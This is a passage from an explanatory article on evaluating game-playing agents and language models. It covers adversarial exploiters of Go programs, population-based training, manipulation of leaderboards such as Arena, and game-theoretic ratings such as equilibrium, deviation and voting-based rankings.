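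No Elo list showed this cycle, because no list included the exploiter. Adding it would not have helped much, because its 97% win rate against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, while its results against people imply one far below it.

Nash averaging would also give an odd result. If the three always beat one another in a cycle, they all tie, so the novice gets the same rating as KataGo. If we add a professional who beats both the novice and the exploiter but loses to KataGo, the professional replaces the novice in the tie. Such a ranking would alert KataGo's developer to a serious weakness, but it would be useless to someone looking for a strong program to practise against.

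A table of results among all the leading Go programs wouldn't have revealed the weakness, because other programs shared it and none of them used the attack. Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which even the best human players almost never beat. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program. Many people had played and studied KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

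The result also limits how much we can conclude from the spinning-top picture. Czarnecki and colleagues found few cycles among the strongest agents, but their Go agents were search programs playing on a 3×3 board. The KataGo exploiter is weak against almost every other opponent, so a sample of agents chosen for general strength will leave it out.

### Defences against known exploiters

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The exploiter soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter further, it won 47% of its games against the updated program at 4,096 search steps.

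Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence, along with two others, on versions of KataGo up to May 2024. KataGo's developer had kept adding positions, including some from newer exploiters. Another retrained exploiter still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. A different exploiter, trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo, found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version and won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move.

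In their second defence, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo partly against the latest exploiter and partly against itself, then trained the exploiter to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the exploiters it had already faced, so a payoff table of those agents would have made it look almost unbeatable. But a new exploiter, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of its games against it at 512 steps of search. More search helped against this exploiter, which won only 4% at 4,096 steps, but the exploiter from the ninth round still won 42% at 65,536.

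For the third defence, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of neural network, in case that type caused the weakness. An exploiter still won 78% of its games against the new program.

Training KataGo against a known attack took little computing and usually worked, but it didn't protect KataGo from an attacker who could adapt. In the nine-round loop, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

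### Strong inside the population, weak outside it

An agent can also do worse than expected against untested opponents that do not try to exploit it. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the two-player version of *Exploding Kittens*, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. A player who draws the Exploding Kitten without a Defuse card loses.

The study ran each of five training recipes once with each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, for a total of ten runs. In four recipes, the agent began by copying six older players, its teachers, and in the fifth it started from random weights. Every agent then played 1.25 million games against both fixed opponents and saved versions of itself.

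The evaluation took another 1.33 million games. After qualifying rounds, 50 agents (ten from each recipe) all played each other. The 20 with the highest ratings played each other again in a playoff, with 2,000 games per pair. They also faced four outsiders: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same information as the agents. The last column gives the average playoff place, ranked by number of opponents beaten.

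| recipe | agents in playoff | wins against language models | against random player | against rule-based program | average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Varied teachers, extra fixed opponents** | 3 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| **GRPO teachers** | 9 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| **No teachers** | 2 | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| **PPO teachers** | 1 | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
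| **Varied teachers** | 5 | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

The recipe with extra fixed opponents did best against all four outsiders, but its agents ranked 17.7th of 20 on average against other trained agents. It differs from the recipe in the bottom row by one setting, which made the program choose from the fixed opponents instead of the whole pool at least 40% of the time. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents that mostly play saved versions of themselves learn to beat strong players with a similar style, but learn less about unfamiliar ones. The study didn't try other percentages to test this.

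The random player and the rule-based program were among the fixed opponents in training, so this recipe had practised against them more than the other recipes had. It led the next recipe by 4.3 points against the language models, which are a fairer test. All ten runs used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the recipes' results would vary if the training were repeated.

All nine playoff agents with GRPO teachers were saved versions of a single run, so an agent's rank depended heavily on how it did against that run.

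The order also depended on how the study counted wins. In the 50-agent round robin, one agent ranked first by share of games won (58.5%) but eighth by number of opponents beaten (38 of 49). It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. Another agent won 57.0% of its games but beat 47 opponents.

Among the top 20 agents, 15% of trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss had decided each pairing. Noise may account for some of these cycles, but in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error. Even if every pair had been evenly matched, chance would have produced only about five such upsets.

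The agents' playoff ranking by opponents beaten was almost unrelated to their ranking by results against the language models, with a rank correlation of −0.12. With 20 agents, that is indistinguishable from zero. The agents had also qualified on high ratings, which leaves less room for a correlation to appear. The unbeaten playoff winner came fourth against the language models, with 92.2% to the leaders' 92.8%. A developer who released the winner would have lost very little, but the runner-up by opponents beaten came 15th against the language models.

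### Scoring winnings and losses together

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) proposed the rock-paper-scissors test that Hennes and colleagues later used for programs written by language models. The test's 43 opponents come from competitions in the early 2000s. Random play ties every opponent on average, even the program that always throws Rock.

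The overall score is a player's average winnings minus its largest loss. The table shows three of the programs, random play, and the best agent the researchers trained.

| player | average winnings | largest loss | overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greenberg** | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| **Iocaine Powder** | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| **Best trained agent** | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| **Phasenbott** | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
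| **Random play** | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |

Phasenbott had the third-highest winnings of the ten best programs but came seventh overall because one opponent beat it heavily. Random play appears to have a weakness only because the largest of 43 noisy averages is usually above zero.

The largest loss still reflects only opponents in the collection. To see how much it missed, the researchers trained eight exploiters against each program. The best exploiter gained an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best of the 43 opponents.

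They also measured how well an agent copes with new opponents. They trained it against 33 of the programs, tested it against the other ten, and repeated this with 50 different splits. The agent won about 220 points per match when trained and tested on the whole collection, but only 120 to 130 against programs it had not trained against. The best trained agent in the table had trained against all 43 programs, so its 258 points probably overstate how it would do against new ones. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) avoids this problem in poker by also testing its agents against opponents they never met in training.

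### Do more training opponents make an agent safer?

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained one main agent against a group of opponents that were all learning to beat it. Despite the title, they didn't copy strong agents or replace weak ones. After training, they froze the main agent and trained new opponents to exploit it.

In a laser-tag game, exploiters needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent that had faced 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. But training that agent took 81 times as much computing, and exploiters that kept training still beat it on average. Longer training made exploiters do worse against the self-play agents, though those results varied widely. In the other game, where one player must infer a target's location from the other's movements, two training opponents helped as much as 16. Czempin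 and Gleave think the number needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows.

What opponents learn may matter more than how many there are. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studied agents that share a limited resource and scored how much a selfish exploiter could take. The score was 6 with no protection, between 1.90 and 2.24 after training against one fixed opponent that always claimed the resource, and between 1.20 and 1.51 after training against a growing pool of learned exploiters. However, where competition was fiercest, the simple fixed opponent took more than the trained exploiter, so the lowest scores understated how much an exploiter could take.

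### Checks for a training loop

A training loop can include fixed opponents from outside, such as scripted programs or agents from other developers. Unlike saved versions of the current agents, these opponents don't all share the current agents' habits, and the program shouldn't delete them when their ratings fall. Alpha-Kitten suggests that including them improves an agent's results against unfamiliar players but worsens its results against agents of its own kind. The right share of outside opponents is unknown, since the study compared only two settings.

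Other opponents should stay out of training, and they must also stay out of selection. If a PBT program copies whichever agent does best against the held-out group, or a developer uses that score to choose which version to release, the agents are still being fitted to those opponents. The held-out group should come from different training runs and preferably different developers, because the Go programs show that even separately built agents can share a blind spot.

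Neither precaution replaces training an exploiter against the exact version that the developer plans to release. PSRO provides part of this check as it runs, because each new agent's gain is a lower bound on how exploitable the current mixture is. That gain doesn't bound the exploitability of any single agent in the mixture, which may be much easier to beat.

To test a release candidate, a developer can train several exploiters with different methods, add a few simple scripted opponents, and record the highest win rate any of them achieves against it, along with the compute and search each side used. The exploiters can then join the training population, as AlphaStar's did. The developer then needs new exploiters for the next test, since KataGo's success against its old ones did little to predict how it would do against a new one.

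## What happens when developers train towards a public leaderboard?

A public leaderboard works like a slow training loop, because the models that developers release to climb it change the next ranking. The prompts also change, because users bring new tasks and languages. A round can take months, but it can also take only days. On Chatbot Arena, Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*).

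*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* simulated AI development guided by rankings, because nobody can rerun several years of the real process under a different ranking to see what would have changed.

### A simulated leaderboard

Each model in the simulation has a score for each of several unrelated skills. Each prompt has a weight for every skill, and its weights add up to 1. One model's lead over another on a prompt is the sum of their score differences, each multiplied by the prompt's weight for that skill. For example, on a prompt that is 60% coding and 40% writing, a model that is two points better at coding and one point worse at writing leads by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

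Each run began with random prompts and models. In every round, the program built candidate models by adding up random improvements, each dividing one point among the skills, until one topped the ranking and joined the leaderboard. One version kept the prompts fixed, while the other also drew 64 random prompts each round and added the best one.

The researchers ran 32 trials comparing Elo with equilibrium ratings, computed at an equilibrium of a game between models and prompts. They measured the entropy of the average model's skills, which is highest when the model is equally good at everything, and did the same for the average prompt. Under Elo, the models' entropy fell steadily as they specialised in whatever skills the starting prompts happened to favour. Adding prompts made both models and prompts narrower still. Under equilibrium ratings, the models kept improving in different skills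 and the prompts stayed varied.

Elo has this effect because it rewards a model's average lead over the others. For a model m, that lead is

p̄ · (m − m̄)

where p̄ is the average prompt, m̄ is the average model, and the dot means multiplying skill by skill and adding up. If the average prompt is 60% coding and 40% writing, an extra point in coding raises the lead by 0.6 and an extra point in writing raises it by only 0.4. A developer who can afford one more point will put all of it into coding, and so will the next developer.

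The new prompts made this worse because of how the program chose them. Under Elo, it picked the prompt with the highest separability, meaning the average size of the lead across all pairs of models. Suppose three models have coding scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the same writing score. The program adds coding prompts because they separate these models well, while writing prompts can't separate them at all. Once the added pure coding prompts equal the original prompts in number, the average prompt is 80% coding, and an extra point in coding counts four times as much as one in writing. Real test designers also use separability, which was one criterion for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena's users.

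An equilibrium rating gives the most weight to prompts that separate the leading models from each other. If the leaders are all equally good at coding, coding prompts lose their weight, and a developer can gain more by improving at a skill on which the leaders differ. In the simulation, the models' focus moved between skills at the same times as the equilibrium moved between sets of prompts.

The equilibrium ratings did better because they reweighted the prompts. Cycles among the models played no part. For a fixed set of prompts, each model's average score is p̄ · m, and the average result between two models is the difference between their scores, so one number per model fits the payoff table exactly. Nash averaging on that table would put all its weight on the best model and produce the same order as Elo, so developers would still train for the most common skill.

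The 32 trials show that the narrowing doesn't depend on one unlucky random draw, but not how strong it is in practice. The simulated skills are unrelated, whereas a real model that trains on mathematics may also get better at coding. The simulated developers optimize only for first place, while real ones must also consider customers, budgets and other tests. Lower entropy means models are more lopsided, but a lopsided model can still be better at its weakest skill than earlier models were.

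The simulation also treats an even spread of skills as the ideal. If 60% of prompts are about coding because that is what people need, a ranking that rewards coding may serve them well. Rewarding coding is a mistake only if the prompts don't reflect what people need, for instance because a few users submit many similar prompts.

### How Arena works

Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It launched as Chatbot Arena in May 2023 and later became LMArena, then Arena. Visitors write their own prompts and vote without knowing which two models they are comparing.

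*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) describes how Arena turns votes into Bradley–Terry ratings. Arena weights each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability of showing that pair of models. If one pair appears ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much, so a model doesn't gain or lose just because Arena shows one of its pairings more often. The leaderboard shows two models as tied when the margins of error around their ratings overlap.

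An early version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* reported more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. By June 2026 there were more than 10 million votes, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena also sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. By June its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December figure, though Constantin notes that customers pay according to use, so the income may not recur.

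SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026. By October the valuation was $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks, and it also decides which models to include, how often to show them and when to retire them. The paid analyses make it easier for developers to train towards the leaderboard, because developers can learn where their models lose as well as where they rank.

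A high rank can mislead in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. Developers may publish only their luckiest results, they may train models to please voters without making the models more useful, and the ranking may leave out important differences even when nobody tries to influence it.

### Publishing only the best result

Singh and colleagues examined data on two million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants under false names and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private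 tests by academic labs.

Picking the highest score from several variants inflates it, even if all the variants are equally good. A rating based on 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. With 27 identical variants, the highest rating would be about 13 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

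LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, as each score had a margin of about 20 points. But a developer exploits this noise by submitting several copies and publishing the highest score.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper puts it at about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another. LMArena replied that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes arrived. The standard error above implies about 14 points for 50 identical variants, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the advantage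 comes from luck alone.

The simulation also let some variants be truly better than others. A developer who tests 20 different variants gains both from luck and from finding the one voters like most. LMArena counted only the luck as a distortion and argued that helping developers find their best model was good.

They also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as there was room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants. This suggests the existing policy hadn't said so clearly, so smaller developers may not have known.

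The rules have since changed. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a privately tested model keeps a "preliminary" label after release until it has enough fresh votes. The next table compares the current rules with the five changes that Singh and colleagues called urgent.

| proposed change | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Publish every score, including those of private variants** | Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a variant |
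| **Limit private variants, for example to three at a time** | Several allowed, with no stated number |
| **Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models** | No quotas |
| **Show the most uncertain pairings more often** | Usually equal chances, with more votes for new and leading models |
| **List all retired models** | Public list |

New votes correct for a variant's luck in testing, because that luck doesn't affect how people vote later. If Arena pools old and new votes, the correction is gradual, so an 11-point advantage from 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after 2,000 more. New votes can't remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing the variant that Arena's voters like best, since new visitors will probably like it too.

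Methods that handle cycles, such as Nash averaging and α-Rank, would not help against selective reporting, because they take the payoff table as given and the lucky votes are already in it. They could even increase the advantage gained from luck, since a few lucky votes in a near-tie can change Nash ratings sharply. Publishing every result, or rating each model only on votes cast after its release, would address the cause directly.

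### Training to please the voters

Private tests also supply training data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Under its 2026 rules, Arena may still give developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models.

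Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Fully open-source models had received another 8.9%. LMArena complained that the researchers had undercounted open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so they mostly disagreed about which models counted as open. Arena also showed the best models more often to give visitors better answers, which gave those models' developers more data.

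Many prompts reappear, so a developer who has past prompts has a partial preview of future tests. Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of the roughly 197,000 prompts Arena had sent to Cohere were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of one small language model, varying only the share of Arena data. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

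| share of Arena data in training | win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| **30%** | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| **70%** | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement on Arena-Hard is equivalent to about 200 Elo points against that opponent. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. It is still good evidence that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts.

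Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena rather than general. The table gives only limited support for this. MMLU tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, and a model could become much better at explaining things to people without improving at that. A fairer test would use open-ended requests from people who don't visit Arena.

In a better-known case, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, which puzzled users who thought it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* relays an explanation from TechCrunch that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the one users could get. Under the 2026 rules, a developer that puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the listed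 and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

That rule ensures that users get the model that earned the rank, but a developer can still release a model it has trained to please voters. The Decoder reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had doubts about Arena's rankings. He found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for daily use, but it ranked much lower on Arena, while some small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top. His experience alone can't settle whether the ranking was wrong, since other users may want different things.

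Whether a game-theoretic rating would help depends on how the model pleases people. If it is very good at one common type of prompt, as in the simulation, equilibrium ratings could reduce the reward for that. If voters prefer its friendly tone on almost every prompt, any method that relies on their votes will rank it highly. The operator would then need to measure something else, such as whether answers are correct or whether they helped the user finish a task. Handling cycles among the models makes no difference in either case.

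### What the ranking leaves out when nobody games it

Arena's ranking could mislead even if every developer published every score and ignored Arena while training its models, because the ranking combines votes from different times, users and kinds of prompt.

The mix of prompts on Arena has changed a lot over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Models still on Arena are tested on the new mix, while retired models keep their results from the old one. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

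A simulation of the effect used four models, A to D, and two types of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. The first thousand votes were mostly about the first type, and the next thousand gradually shifted to the second. When D retired halfway through, its rating rested almost entirely on the first type, where it usually lost to B. When D retired early, B and C ended up higher, and A and D lower, than when all four stayed to the end.

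Arena says its weighting keeps the ratings unbiased however often each pair appears. The weighting can correct for an uneven number of votes between two models, but not for missing votes on new prompts that a retired model never answered. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates in their simulation to make this effect visible, so it doesn't measure how many real models are ranked wrongly. An operator could find out by temporarily bringing back a few retired models and comparing their new ratings with their old ones.

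A table of average results can also hide disagreement between users. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two sets of voters that produce the same results for every pair of models, even though 40% of the voters in one set dislike all of the top three models.

Nash averaging or α-Rank would capture some of what a single rating leaves out, but they would add little on the overall table, because the cyclic part of Chatbot Arena's votes was small in the studies described earlier. Neither method could distinguish Haghtalab and colleagues' two sets of voters, because both sets produce the same table. The methods also could not correct D's outdated results.

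The simulation of developers training towards a ranking suggests that more of the missing information is in the prompts than in the matches between models. Using the prompts as in the simulation requires knowing how each model would do on each prompt, but Arena normally sends a visitor's prompt to only two models.

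## What could a leaderboard publish instead of one rating per model?

The simplest addition is the payoff table. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish head-to-head win rates for Game Arena's chess and poker tournaments, along with full game records, so developers can see which opponents beat their models. But a table for a hundred models has thousands of entries, so a large leaderboard still needs a summary.

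### Separate rankings by task

Arena already ranks models separately for several kinds of prompt, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used eight of these rankings as a standard for testing their method in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. Haghtalab and colleagues describe Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 system that produces a separate set of Bradley–Terry ratings for each prompt.

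Separate rankings for each category show which models are specialists. Ranking by language would also keep the ratings from shifting when the mix of languages changes, as it has with the growth in Russian prompts on Arena. Separate rankings are less precise, though, because each uses fewer votes. If 3,000 votes are spread evenly over 20 categories, a rating's standard error rises from about 6 points to about 28, enough to hide most differences between neighbouring models.

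Many readers will also want one overall list. Game Arena ranks models separately in each game, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan to add a combined rating because separate results are hard to interpret as a whole. A combined rating requires someone to decide how much each task counts.

### Equilibrium ratings

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* lets a game between three players set the weights:

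- The prompt player chooses a prompt and earns more the more clearly it separates the two models the others have chosen.
- The king chooses a model and earns between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers its answer to the rebel's.
- The rebel chooses a model and earns the opposite of the king's payoff, or −1 if it chooses the same model as the king.

Without the penalty for matching, the king and the rebel could both choose the best model, and no prompt would separate them. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by switching to it at equilibrium. Models the king already uses have a rating of zero, and worse choices have negative ratings.

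This game has many equilibria, and they give different ratings. In the paper's data, 80 of them involve no randomness, so a leaderboard based on any one of these would depend on a single prompt. Only five prompts appear across the 80. On each of the five, one model clearly beats all 16 others, so the rebel loses whichever model it chooses. The winner is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro on two and Gemini 1.5 Flash on one.

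The method selects an equilibrium by starting with players who choose at random, then gradually making them more responsive to their payoffs. This traces a path that ends at one equilibrium. Ordinary entropy starts the path with equal weight on every choice, so clones can change which equilibrium it reaches. For example, if a player can choose A or any of three copies of B, the copies together start with 75% of the weight, instead of the 50% that a single B would have.

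The repair is a new measure, affinity entropy, which takes account of how similar the choices are. With exact copies and the paper's settings, it reduces to

1 − (sum of the squared total weights of each group of copies)

For A and the three copies of B, equal weights give 1 − (1/16 + 9/16) = 0.375. Putting half the weight on A and splitting the other half among the copies gives 0.5, the maximum. The path therefore starts from the same place with or without the copies.

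The researchers tested this on 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. For every prompt and pair of models, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the two answers eight times, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 verdicts. The resulting ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro had dropped well down the Elo ranking. It was still first under the equilibrium ratings with 500 copies, but versions of those ratings that used ordinary entropy did not keep their order.

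They also added up to 1,000 near-copies, whose payoffs differed from the originals' by at most 0.01. The method has no guarantee for near-copies, but its ranking changed far less than Elo's. Affinity entropy probably contributed little to this stability, because under the paper's settings it treats two prompts as almost unrelated even when their payoffs differ this little.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the only judge and the top-ranked model. The researchers warned that it may have favoured its own answers, and that nobody should read the ranking as an objective assessment. Protection against copies doesn't help here, because a judge's bias can affect every verdict.

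If one person submits the same prompt 250 times to hurt a model, a leaderboard should ignore the repeats, but if 250 people need help with the same task, the repeats are evidence of demand. The payoff table would be the same in both cases, so an operator would need other information to tell them apart, such as who submitted each prompt.

Game Arena uses this method for Werewolf, which needs no judge, and splits each model's rating by role. For example, the Seer role lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. The Seer secretly learns another player's role each night and has to persuade the others without becoming a target. A developer can act on a weakness in one role more easily than on a single rating.

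The overall equilibrium ranking in Werewolf agreed with the rankings from Elo and OpenSkill, another rating system, but the equilibrium ratings had narrower margins of error and separated the top models better. Some of this precision may come from the method itself, because every model included in the equilibrium has a rating of about zero in any sample of games.

### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose an equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator recommends a model to each player and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. A model's deviation rating is the average amount a player would gain by ignoring the coordinator and always using that model. At equilibrium, the rating is never above zero.

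The ratings come from a repeated calculation:

1. Find the coordinator's plan that makes the largest of these gains as low as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the choices that prevent it from going lower.
3. Repeat with the remaining choices until all of them have ratings.

Each round is a linear program. Several plans may be equally good, but they all give the same ratings.

In an invented example with two tasks, two players each choose a model and a third chooses the task. Each of the first two players earns their own model's score on that task minus the other model's score. The third player earns the size of the difference.

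| | coding | writing | average | average with nine more copies of the coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 80 | 60 | 70 | 78.2 |
| **Y** | 60 | 80 | 70 | 61.8 |
| **Z** | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The best plan picks coding and writing equally often and tells both players to use X for coding and Y for writing, so their models always score 80. A player who always used X would average 70, so X's rating is −10. The same is true of Y and Z. Adding nine copies of the coding task puts X far ahead on average score, but the deviation ratings stay at −10 because the ten coding tasks share the weight that the single coding task had before.

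The proof for any game uses the same idea. Copying an option adds a condition identical to an existing one, and the coordinator can divide the option's weight among its copies without changing anyone's gain. The possible gains therefore stay the same, and so do the ratings.

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Average scores and Elo gave almost the same ratings as each other, but deviation ratings put GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a four-way tie for first place. They could also show which tasks kept each model there. Claude's strength was generating code, Gemini's was summarising, and GPT-4o's was a puzzle about connections between words.

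Deviation ratings can be computed from a score for every model on every task. LiveBench already has these scores, so the operator of a benchmark like this could publish deviation ratings without collecting new data. Arena would have to collect more data, because it compares only two models on most prompts.

The main objection is that the weights don't reflect how often people need each task. If 90% of a company's requests are for coding, X averages 78 for that company and Y averages 62, but their deviation ratings are equal. The method also gives a ten-point lead the same value on every task, even if the lead is much harder to achieve on one task than on another.

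Marris and colleagues also used the ratings to select strategies. They started with eight random strategies per player, and in each round they replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Selecting by deviation rating moved the population closer to an equilibrium in both a zero-sum game and a game that wasn't zero-sum, while selecting by average payoff did so only in the zero-sum game. This is a direct test of selection by a rating that ignores copies, but the setup is much simpler than population-based training because the strategies didn't learn and the program never copied good ones.

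### Rankings for users who disagree

Equilibrium and deviation ratings preserve differences between prompts, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues want to preserve differences between people. In their example, two groups of users produce the same head-to-head results for six models, A to F.

| group | share of users | order of preference, best first |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | A B C D E F |
| **1** | 40% | F E D C B A |
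| **2** | 10% | A B C F D E |
| **2** | 10% | C B D F E A |
| **2** | 10% | C D A F B E |
| **2** | 10% | A E B F D C |
| **2** | 10% | B E D F A C |
| **2** | 10% | A D E F C B |
| **2** | 10% | A D E F B C |
| **2** | 10% | B C E F A D |
| **2** | 10% | B C E F D A |
| **2** | 10% | A C D F E B |

In both groups, for every pair of models, 60% of users prefer the one whose letter comes first in the alphabet. Any method that uses only these percentages must give both groups the same ranking, and Bradley–Terry ranks A, B and C highest. In group 2, these three include every user's favourite model, but in group 1 they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

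The researchers detect this with a condition called local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, the share of users who prefer it to all k models is at most 1/k. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all meet the condition. In group 1, the top three fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer F to all of A, B and C. Moving F up to third place fixes this.

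But 60% of group 1 think F is the worst of the six models, and this list would put it third. The list works for people who try several models and keep the one they like. It would mislead someone who assumes the third model is better than the fourth.

Haghtalab and colleagues' methods build a ranking by looking for models that suit the users whom earlier choices served badly. This requires asking the same person to make a series of comparisons, each depending on their previous answers, so the methods can't run on votes that Arena has already collected. The researchers therefore tested them on simulated users. They took 20 leading models, computed a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of Arena's 20 largest prompt categories, and generated users whose preferences varied around those rankings.

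When users in the same category agreed closely, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and top five. With more variation within categories it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it never failed, because no large group shared the same complaint. The new methods met the condition every time, but their proven guarantee is much weaker. Even for a single set of k models, it only limits the dissatisfied share to about 16/k, which is more than 100% for a top ten.

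All the disagreement in this test came from prompt categories, so separate rankings by category would have shown it too. The new methods would be more useful where an operator can't identify the groups in advance, such as when some people prefer brief answers and others prefer long ones.

### Voting rules and tiers

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* proposed treating evaluation as an election. Each task, prompt or game is a voter that ranks the models, and a voting rule combines the ballots. This avoids comparing points in a video game with accuracy in mathematics, because each ballot contains only a ranking.

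Voting also discards the size of each lead. Suppose model A beats model B by one point on three tasks and loses by 40 points on two others. If each task counts as one vote, A wins three to two, though its average score is more than 15 points lower. Marris and colleagues consider this the main disadvantage of voting methods.

Some voting rules are unaffected by extra copies of a candidate. One of them, the maximal lottery, dates from the 1960s and resembles Nash averaging. It picks a winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival would beat the pick on average. Duplicate ballots still count, because elections are supposed to give more weight to more popular preferences. If a leaderboard treats models as candidates and prompts as ballots, such a rule can protect it from a company that enters ten versions of a model, but not from one that submits the same prompt ten times.

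If majorities form a cycle, an operator can also declare the models in it tied. *BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) does this when a language model ranks documents by relevance to a search. It draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and puts two documents in the same tier if you can follow arrows from each one to the other. In its example, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, while all three lose to A and beat E and F. The resulting ranking is A first, then B, C and D tied, then E, then F.

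If no two models tie, the top tier would be the sink component that α-Rank finds. Tiers also rank the remaining models, whereas α-Rank scores them all zero. If an extra copy of Rock were added, Rock, Paper and Scissors would still share a tier.

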